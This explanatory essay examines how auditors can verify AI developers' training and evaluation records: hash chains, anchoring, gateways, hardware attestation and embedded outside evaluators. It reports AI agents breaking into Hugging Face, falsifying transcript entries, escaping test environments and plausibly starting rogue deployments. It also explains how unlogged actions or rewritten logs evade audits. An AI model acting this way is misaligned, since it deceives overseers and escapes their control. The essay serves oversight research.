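# Verifying AI training and evaluation records when the audited company supplies the data

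## Company-held records and the ways they can mislead an auditor

An audit of an AI developer is an outsider's check on the developer's claims about its own work, such as what data went into a model, how the model scored on a test of hacking skill, or what it did when it ran with nobody watching. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and test their models on computers they own or rent, and auditors are rarely present, so they rely on records. Nearly all of these are company-held records, meaning that the audited party (the company or team under examination) writes them, stores them or selects which ones to hand over. An audit that relies on them could go smoothly and still miss the worst thing that happened.

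### What AI development leaves behind

Training a large model means running one program across thousands of chips for weeks or months. Software called a job scheduler assigns chips to tasks and logs who submitted each job, when it started and how many chips it used. A data manifest lists the files used in training. The training code records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, and a plot of the loss over time is called the loss curve. The code also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The machines produce telemetry, automatic readings such as how busy each chip is and how much power it draws.

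Testing also produces records, including the evaluation's settings (model version, tasks, number of attempts and tools), the scores, and the transcripts. A transcript records the inputs, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results for one run. When a model works as an agent, taking actions on a computer instead of only answering questions, a program called a harness passes those actions to the computer and usually writes the transcript too.

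| Record | What writes it | Who stores it | Who picks what the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | Scheduling software | The developer, or the cloud company it rents from | The developer |
| Data manifest | The developer's data team and its scripts | The developer | The developer |
| Checkpoints and loss curves | The training code | The developer | The developer |
| Chip-use and power readings | Chips, servers and meters | The developer or the data-centre operator; the electricity supplier has its own meter for the site | The developer, unless the operator or supplier reports directly |
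| Evaluation settings and scores | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | The developer for its own tests; for an outsider's tests it still decides which models to make available |
| Transcripts | The harness | Whoever runs the harness, usually the developer | The developer |

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness writes the transcript. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could use to check it. The other three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes that too. Official guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise makes an agent's developer responsible for building its logs and whoever deploys it responsible for configuring them.

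An outsider that runs its own tests is better off, but it still depends on the company. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). It reported that OpenAI had provided access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR used these to produce its own scores, but OpenAI chose the inputs, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

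Often no single file contains all the records an auditor needs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes organisations whose records of a deployed model are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An auditor there depends on employees to know what exists and where to look, so employees are selecting the evidence, whether or not they realise it.

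### Five ways a record can mislead

The first failure people think of is alteration, in which someone changes an entry so that a failed test appears to have passed.

A record can also mislead by omitting entries. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one action per turn from the model it runs. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single action, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In 19 of 28 runs, it rejected replies for this or one other reason and kept no trace of them, though everything the transcripts did record was true.

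A record may also be missing because the event was never recorded, rather than because someone deleted it. For example, an engineer might approve an emergency change to a live model by phone, when the company's tools track code and settings in detail but have no field for approvals.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails to outside addresses, while the company's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four. An auditor who had only the log would have no reason to suspect a discrepancy. The log may have dropped an entry, or the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log did not cover. It is also possible that a person used the same account, in which case the agent's log is correct.

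Averages can hide short events. If a developer reports the use of a 10,000-chip cluster hour by hour, a job that occupies 500 otherwise idle chips for six minutes raises that hour's figure by half a percentage point, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Random sampling can also miss false records. If an auditor re-checks *n* randomly chosen segments out of *N*, and *k* of the segments are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. With 20 checks on 1,000 segments, the auditor will miss a single false segment 98% of the time and will miss all of ten false segments about 82% of the time. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) acknowledge this limit in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They write that any check that uses much less compute than repeating the training will almost certainly miss a false data list that differs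 from the true one in only a few items, so they aim to catch large deviations.

Finally, the developer may hand over accurate records that don't represent the full set. Suppose it tests a model's hacking skill under three settings and passes on only the full, accurate report for the setting with the lowest score. The auditor can verify every number in that report and still underestimate what the model can do.

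Of these, only alteration normally requires an intention to deceive. The others happen in honest companies because of a design choice in a harness, a reporting interval chosen to save disk space, or a search that was too narrow. These problems also occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at first from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Some transcripts had pieces missing, and some had entries that the agents had falsified. A company's good faith matters a great deal in deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't make an incomplete record complete.

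An auditor who reads a transcript carefully can still miss that it has been altered. Dai and colleagues took 115 transcripts of coding runs and made one change in a copy of each, either removing an item, rewriting one, or adding something that never happened. Of three AI models, the one that best told altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Human annotators, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers had screened out clumsy changes, so these rates apply to alterations made with some care. In a separate test, two of the models judged whether transcripts were faithful accounts. One rejected 7 of the 14 transcripts that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, and the other rejected 8 of 14 and 11 of 14, so neither showed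 any ability to detect the omissions.

### Integrity and completeness

People regularly confuse a record's integrity with its completeness. A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was written, and it is complete if it includes every event it should.

Numbered records can reveal that an entry was removed, but not that one was never made. If a shop owner tears receipt 47 out of a numbered book, the gap between 46 and 48 shows it, but if the owner takes cash and writes no receipt, the numbers continue without a break. Digital logs can use a hash chain in place of numbered pages, with each entry carrying a digital fingerprint of the one before it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, for AI systems, recomputing the chain shows whether anyone altered or removed an entry afterwards, but an action that nobody logged leaves no gap.

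A record can have perfect integrity and still be false if someone wrote a false entry at the time and never changed it. Zhao points out that financial auditors have a separate word, "occurrence", for whether the recorded events really happened. Their standard on assessing risk distinguishes this from "completeness", which is whether the record includes all the events that happened.

Completeness also makes sense only relative to a stated scope. A perfect log of one data centre contains no information about another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed audit protocol, includes a rule that a record with no stated scope counts only for the part that was observed. That seems right, and it is stricter than it sounds, because a folder of transcripts with no statement of how many runs took place would count as evidence only about those transcripts.

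Tamper protection guards against log entries being changed or later removed. A log can pass every integrity check and still mislead an auditor if an event was never recorded, an hourly average hid a spike, or the company chose files that make it look good.

### Proving that something happened, and proving that nothing did

If a developer claims that a training run took place in March, a few authentic records can confirm it, such as a scheduler entry, checkpoints from the right dates, and a loss curve that fits them. It doesn't matter much if other records are missing.

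A company's files can't prove that no other run took place, or that no agent left its test environment. Even if an auditor reads every file the company holds and finds no sign of such an event, it may have happened without leaving an entry. Records can also be lost. In Zhao's example, an authorization server's records for one hour disappear in a storage migration, and an email from that hour has no approval on file. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", because someone may have approved it and the record may have been lost.

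Claims that contain the word "every" are also easier to contradict than to support. If a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends, one authenticated email without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete for the period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every email, and must then check that each one was approved. The company's own log cannot supply that evidence, because the log can be identical whether or not the company has left out a violation, as Zhao also proves formally.

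A clean record is still some evidence that no escape occurred. Its strength depends on *d*, the probability that the records would show an escape if one had occurred. Assuming the records never show a false escape, a clean record multiplies the odds of an escape by 1 − *d*. At *d* = 0.99 the odds fall a hundredfold, at *d* = 0.5 they halve, and at *d* = 0 they don't change. An auditor working from company-held records usually has no good estimate of *d*. Worse, *d* may be lowest for the events that matter most, because once an agent gets out of its test environment, that environment's logs may no longer record what it does.

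A developer's claim that something did not happen becomes feasible to check if it covers only named machines and dates, and if every event of the relevant kind must pass through a point where someone other than the developer records it, as outgoing email passes through a gateway. Even then, according to Zhao, an auditor cannot establish that no action bypassed every recorded path.

A company can also record something that never happened, such as a safety test it wants credit for but never ran. Its records are therefore most convincing when they show something it would rather not reveal. Zhao's proofs rely on the assumption that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, which is reasonable for misconduct but much less so for actions the company wants credit for.

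### How outside assessment grew

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report that followed an April 2019 workshop, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked how developers could make claims about their systems that others could verify. They recommended work on third-party auditing, partly because they doubted that developers had enough incentive to report accurately on themselves. They also recommended audit trails and precise measurement of computing power. They noted that developers could already log training runs and model outputs, but that AI had no equivalent of the detailed audit trail requirements in other safety-critical industries. They listed completeness and tamperproofing as separate considerations in designing these trails.

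Outside assessment grew faster than the means of checking the information assessors received. By November 2025, OpenAI was describing third-party assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Two months later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most such assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers that shared non-public information did so under individually negotiated contracts and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

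Incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, led AI companies to give outside evaluators more access. In September, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that these assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is far more than outsiders could see in 2020, but OpenAI writes and stores almost all of these records itself.

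Proposals for making such records trustworthy take three approaches. The first would leave record-keeping with the company but make its logs tamper-evident. Ojewale and colleagues propose this for the whole life of a model, from training data to release decisions. The second would bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic has said it will grant such access, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The third, which Dai and colleagues take, would require a second record of the same events from a writer the audited party does not control, and would compare the two.

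## The case for company logs that cannot be secretly altered

The least disruptive way to make a developer's records more trustworthy is to let the developer keep them but make any later change detectable. Developers already log much of what an auditor wants to know, so this approach needs no new access or meters. It also adds little delay and takes little storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, tested mostly on simulated work. The log typically delayed each action by about 48 microseconds and needed 512 bytes to store it, or 51 megabytes for 100,000 actions.

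### What such a log has in its favour

Logs from inside the company contain detail that outside measurements lack. A power meter can show that a cluster was busy at 3 a.m., but usually only the harness's transcript shows what the agent read, which command it ran and what came back. Dai and colleagues gave three AI models the transcripts of coding runs and asked them to identify the software fault the agent had been working on. The models were correct in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs. When given only the finished code, none was correct in more than 17%.

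Recording events as they happen, in a log where every later change leaves a trace, also makes it much harder for a company to tailor its records to an inquiry. When an agent runs a strange command, nobody yet knows whether a regulator will ask about it six months later. A company with an ordinary log can wait for the question and then edit the entry. If later edits would be visible, the company has to decide what to leave out when it first records the event, when it knows least about which entries will matter.

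A false entry commits the company to one dated version of events, which a leaked file, a former employee or a customer's own copy could contradict years later. If twenty people know that an entry is false, and each independently has a 3% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Colleagues don't decide independently, so the real figure could be much lower. The risk of exposure also deters only falsehoods that somebody knows about, so it doesn't prevent unnoticed gaps, such as those left when SWE-agent discards a model's reply without saving it.

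The company should also sign a statement of what the log is supposed to include, such as every agent run on a named cluster in March, so that the same threat covers missing entries. Without that statement, a witness to an unlogged run doesn't contradict anything the company has claimed.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint unpredictably. SHA-256, which most of these logs use, produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint.

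In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. For example, a log might record how many network requests a test environment blocked on each of five days: 12, 45, 31, 8 and 27. A toy fingerprint that can be worked out by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new count, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from zero, entry 1 has the fingerprint 12. Entry 2 gives 10 × 12 + 45 = 165, which leaves 68. Suppose someone later changes the third count from 31 to 13.

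| Entry | Original count | Original fingerprint | Count after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 68 | 45 | 68 |
| 3 | 31 | 32 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 37 | 8 | 51 |
| 5 | 27 | 9 | 27 | 52 |

If the culprit changes only the count, an auditor who recomputes entry 3 gets 14 and finds 32 in the log. Replacing the 32 with 14 creates a mismatch at entry 4, where the auditor gets 51 and finds 37. To remove every mismatch, the culprit has to rewrite all the fingerprints from entry 3 onwards, and the log then ends in 52 instead of 9. The rewritten log would look consistent to an auditor seeing it for the first time, but one who had written down the 9 at the end of day five would know that someone had changed it.

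(With the toy function, a forger could also hide the change by altering entry 4 from 8 to 91, which brings its fingerprint back to 37. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change for SHA-256.)

A chain is weakest at its final entry, because no later entry depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten different positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the final entry.

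### Merkle trees and anchors

To check one entry against a chain, an auditor needs all the entries after it, which is awkward when there are a million of them and most are confidential. A Merkle tree solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs. Hashing the fingerprints of 1,048,576 entries two at a time leaves 524,288 fingerprints, a second round leaves 262,144, and the twentieth leaves one, called the root.

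To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and twenty fingerprints, one for the neighbour it was paired with in each round. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbour's fingerprint, combines that with the next, and after twenty steps should arrive at the root. The twenty fingerprints total 640 bytes and do not reveal what the other entries contain. They also fix the entry's position, so the auditor can request entries by randomly chosen number and the company can't substitute more flattering ones.

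All of this depends on the auditor having the right root, or the right final fingerprint of a chain. An anchor provides this by having the company deposit the fingerprint with an outside party at a known time. After that, the company cannot rewrite anything the fingerprint covers without producing a mismatch. An anchor also exposes a company that shows different versions of its log to different readers, because only one version can match the deposit, even if each is internally consistent.

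The outside party could be the auditor, a timestamping service, a public log of fingerprints or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain unless the two sides of a dispute have agreed in advance on a neutral keeper, in which case they concede that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At one entry per second, the company would have at most 100 seconds to rewrite recent entries before they were anchored. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the low-fee network to about $23.

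An anchor doesn't protect entries that an intruder writes after taking over the machine, since those are false from the start. Someone also has to notice if the company's deposits arrive late or stop. If the company destroys the log, the anchor proves that the log existed but can't restore it, though an inspector could draw conclusions from the loss. A chain with frequent anchors works well against later alteration, and I can see no serious technical argument for a developer to go without one.

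### An audit trail for a model's whole life

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail in which small pieces of code attached to a developer's existing tools write an entry whenever fine-tuning starts, the training code saves a checkpoint, an evaluation finishes or a new version goes live. People's decisions go into the same chained log. A manager who approves a release or waives a normal safeguard has to enter a name, a reason and the scope of the decision.

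In one example, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product to a customer. Months later, the bank's investigators could filter the log by deployment and date to see which version of the model was live, what instructions it had, who had approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency change. They would still need to work out why the assistant gave bad advice, but they wouldn't have to reconstruct the basic facts from memory.

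Consistent fields make such searches practical. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check in a simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of their structured log returned only the correct one. They wrote both the incident and the queries, and a company with mature search tools would probably do better than their text search.

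A structured audit trail can reveal some omissions without outside evidence. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, for high-risk uses, the rules could require an approval entry before any deployment entry. An auditor could then spot a logged deployment with no approval entry, but not a deployment that nobody logged.

They also published a working version in Python, which starts its chain from the fixed word "GENESIS" and includes a program that recomputes every fingerprint and reports the first mismatch. Outside anchoring is optional in their design, and the working version stores its chain in an ordinary file. The program would catch someone who changed an old entry without recomputing the fingerprints, but anyone who can write to the file could recompute them from that entry on and go undetected. The paper's claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the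 trail is therefore too strong without an anchor. The paper claims less about completeness, describing a verified trail as "complete relative to the stored log". Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal".

### Two histories behind one log

Zhao proves that this gap can't be closed using the log alone. Suppose an agent sends two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid approvals, and logs them. Now suppose it also sends an unapproved email, *c*, but doesn't log it. The auditor receives the same log in both cases, so any fixed rule for turning records into verdicts must return the same verdict. But the claim "every email had an approval" is true in the first case and false in the second, so a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them. A sound rule, which Zhao defines as one that never returns a wrong verdict, must therefore answer "undecidable"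 if it reads only this log.

The argument applies to a log of any length, as long as a violation could have happened without changing any record that the audited party doesn't write. It still applies if the log uses signatures, hash chains and anchors. Email *c* was never in the log, so the entries, their signatures and the anchored fingerprint are identical in both histories.

A single email can still refute the claim. If a complete, independent list of approvals doesn't cover that email, the claim is false in every history that fits the records.

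A defender of company logs could fairly object that soundness is far too strict a standard, since financial auditors sample transactions and offer reasonable assurance rather than certainty. The proof doesn't make a clean log worthless. Under the formula in the previous section, a clean log lowers the odds of a violation by an amount that depends on *d*, the probability that the log would have shown a violation if one had occurred.

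Anchoring raises *d*. Suppose that out of 100 violations, an ordinary log shows 60 at the time of the audit, because employees deleted the entries for 20 and the software never logged the other 20. Anchoring would expose the deletions and raise *d* from 0.6 to 0.8. A clean log would then multiply the odds of a violation by 0.2 instead of 0.4. But these figures are invented, and an auditor couldn't get real ones from the log, because it has no record of the events that the software missed.

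### The fourth email

Zhao's fictional email case shows what can happen when an auditor has other records to compare with a signed log. The log lists three messages, but the mail gateway shows four. The firm in the example claims that "a person approves every external email", which Zhao first restates as a rule an auditor can check. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 must be covered by a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the gateway records deliveries.

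All three records agree for one email, which complied with the policy. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the message to the approved recipient with a matching attachment.

On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address. Its log shows that a user confirmed the message in the chat window, but the server has no record of a grant for it. If the server's records are complete for the period, this email alone refutes the firm's claim. The log entry may be accurate about the click, but the agent's own interface wrote it, and the policy requires an approval that the server recorded. Zhao proves a matching result for approvals: if only the audited party records them, no sound rule can confirm that a person gave them.

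The signed log with three emails passes every integrity check, but no outsider holds an anchor for it, so the firm could have rebuilt the chain without the fourth message. An anchored log would also have passed if the agent had never logged that message. The server has no grant for the fourth email, which makes it look like another violation. Zhao's verdict is still "undecidable", because the policy on the agent's emails doesn't apply if a person sent it from the same account. Comparing the log with the server's record revealed that something was wrong, but for the auditor to find out what, the gateway would also have to record which program connected to it.

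### Testing a hash chain on working software

Dai and colleagues tested the same weakness with real harnesses. Their benchmark, Hearsay, uses five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks. Eight tasks re-create failures from production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs.

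The test most relevant to sealed logs added a hash chain to the transcripts of a harness called aider, then made aider falsify them as it wrote them. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28, as it should have, because nobody had changed the transcripts after aider wrote them.

Meanwhile, a separate process had kept a ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. Comparing the ledger and transcript exposed all 28 falsehoods, because omissions appeared only in the ledger, while inventions and rewrites appeared only in the transcript. The ledger was hash-chained, and a public service timestamped it. The same techniques had failed to help with aider's transcript, but here they protected a record that aider had not written.

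The researchers knew in advance what was false in those 28 runs, which made the test easy. They also ran harder tests. On the DeepSeek runs, comparing transcripts with ledgers caught 109 of 115 alterations. The false alarm rate there is hard to judge because the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered transcripts under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, but only one after they added more exceptions. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they fixed every rule in advance. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the only unaltered transcripts it flagged were 15 from which SWE-agent had dropped content. This result is more convincing, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so it is weak evidence about agents that work for days.

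Careful reading was a poor substitute for logs that cannot be secretly altered, since even the AI reader best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones missed about half of the alterations. The AI readers also overestimated how many of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words. Their answers put the share between 87% and 96%, but a mechanical check put it at 69%, 48% and 41%.

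Of the sixteen harnesses surveyed, only DeepSeek's has even a basic seal, a checksum computed over its own record. An AI model judged the harnesses from their source code, and a model from another company reached the same verdict on whether an outsider could check the record in fifteen of the sixteen cases. The survey covers only harnesses with public source code, so it leaves out Claude Code and any harnesses that developers keep private.

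### Moving the log to a gateway

Defenders of company logs have a good reply, which is to move logging from the harness to a component that every action must pass through. Zhao's proof allows for this. If every email has to go through a gateway that records it, no email can be sent without changing the gateway's log, so the two histories can be told apart. Zhao advises companies to route important actions through such a component, and points out that the EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

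The arrangement is feasible at a small scale. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging component, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also found that logging at only one point is not enough. In 14 runs, they changed the harness to rewrite failed software tests as passes before the results reached the model or the transcript. The log of messages to the model then contained the same false results as the transcript. The separate log of running programs still contained the failure codes, which revealed the false results in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

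It also matters who controls the gateway. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. That should catch an agent, or a team hiding something from its managers, but it is much weaker if the auditor suspects the managers. Dai and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because whoever operates the ledger could rewrite it. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs and found that the copies matched the ledger exactly. This is strong evidence when the audited party buys its model from another company, but if OpenAI were being audited, it would own the stored copies as well as the ledger.

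Hardware attestation could reduce the need to trust whoever operates the gateway. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The gateway's makers publish its code and the fingerprint of the finished program.
2. When the gateway starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded into a protected area.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer.
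4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.

If they match, the gateway is running the published code, including the part that logs every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this as future work and have not built it. They note that an attacker might steal the signing key or find a way around the protected area, but the auditor would no longer have to rely on the company's word that it had left logging on.

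An attested gateway would make a company's log much better evidence about the machines behind it, but would provide no evidence about machines that connect some other way. The company could run an attested gateway on one cluster and an unlogged agent on another, and every signature would still be valid. To rule that out, an auditor needs a list of the company's machines and network connections that doesn't come only from the company.

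## The case for giving outside evaluators the access of an employee

An auditor who receives sealed logs can't tell which records are missing, but an outside evaluator with a desk in the building, a company laptop and a login can look for them. Supporters of embedded evaluators think this access is the only serious way to check a large AI developer, because the developer has too many records to hand over and many are hard to understand unless the people who made them explain them.

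Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, makes this case in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. It warns that the arrangement could achieve little if evaluators don't get enough access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

### Following a lead inside the company

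Employee-level access helps most when a company has accurate records but would show an outsider only some of them. An evaluator who can search the company's results would find any hacking tests it ran but left out of its report. An evaluator who can read a harness's source code could learn that it discards some replies, as SWE-agent does, and that its transcripts are therefore incomplete.

Interviews can reveal events that nobody wrote down, such as approvals given by phone. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who is present during training can also test a model partway through, or ask the company to keep transcripts that it would otherwise delete.

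Evaluators should also be able to go back and ask for more records. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and Reuters reported that they received a more complete set only on their third visit.

METR's access has grown in stages. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer that was trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) saw the unredacted version of a later sabotage report and could judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Two months later, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to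 non-public information than it had received before.

That report concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the work drew on the companies' most capable internal models and on information about how the companies used them. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing public products.

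### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. For example, an auditor might conclude that a released model usually refuses to help with cyberattacks, assuming the company has described the model and its safeguards correctly. The best current assessments already reach this level, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for every developer whose models are within about a year of the state of the art.

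At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and can assess risks across the company. Company-wide assessment matters because a sound audit of a released model does not cover a more capable one that the company uses only internally. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would make even fewer assumptions and would examine the full range of a company's systems, processes and risks. Only AAL-4 would let them rule out serious deception. The paper calls for research and early trials to make both levels technically and organisationally feasible.

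The access an auditor needs depends on the audit's level and scope. It can include a model's internal workings, training processes, governance records, staff interviews, and records of how the company allocates computing power.

By these definitions, employee-level access is closest to AAL-2, below the top of the scale, because employees mostly trust their company's systems. An engineer who searches the job database for last week's training runs doesn't normally ask whether the database includes all of them.

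### METR's two proposals

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to systematically log cases in which agents act against people's intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such cases in its Frontier Risk Report.

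Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators would then look for the cause in training. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If agents sometimes broke out of test environments during training and scored well, training may have taught them to do it. METR therefore wants investigators to run AI classifiers over the training data to count similar incidents. A stronger test would be an ablation, in which researchers remove the suspect data, train again, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

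Investigators would also need to run the models involved and put them in similar situations. This would give them new evidence the company had not selected, though they would still depend on the company to supply the right models. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

METR's October proposal calls for assessing alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) without waiting for an incident. According to Mother Jones, it outlines a way to work out the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. That month, METR also asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and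 limits on access.

### How much access is enough

Deeper access doesn't always produce a better audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, as auditors. They varied each probe's depth of access to the audited model, its number of queries, and its size.

The first task, which used 1,650 small models, was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. Sampling error may explain why more queries help. With 50 yes-or-no predictions for each group, about half of them yes, the measured gap has a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1. With 5,000 predictions for each group, which an auditor can collect by seeing only the model's answers, the standard error falls to 0.01.

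In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's layers was decisive in this task, and the layers nearest the input helped most. In the third task, which was to detect lies by four large language models, access to one layer inside the model was crucial, and deeper access added little. When the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, larger probes helped, but deeper access did not always help.

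An auditor who can't get one kind of access can sometimes compensate with more queries or more computing power. This works least well for catching a developer that substitutes answers, the case that matters most when the audited party supplies the evidence. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not.

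But the researchers tested only access to a model's internals, not access to job records, source code or staff. They suggest that others could extend the method to documentation and logs. The first two tasks also used very small models. The study is good evidence that access requirements should depend on the question an evaluator is trying to answer, but weak evidence about how much of a company the evaluator needs to see.

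### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, and said Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

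OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduced many of the terms from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. A dash in the table means that neither those announcements nor the press reports named in this section include the term.

| Agreement | Duration | Data access | Choice of interviewees | Funding | Control over publication |
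|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | — | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR takes no payment | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic and Faculty | — | Still under discussion in October | — | Anthropic pays | Still under discussion in October |
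| OpenAI and METR | First phase covers one training run | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | — | METR takes no payment | — |
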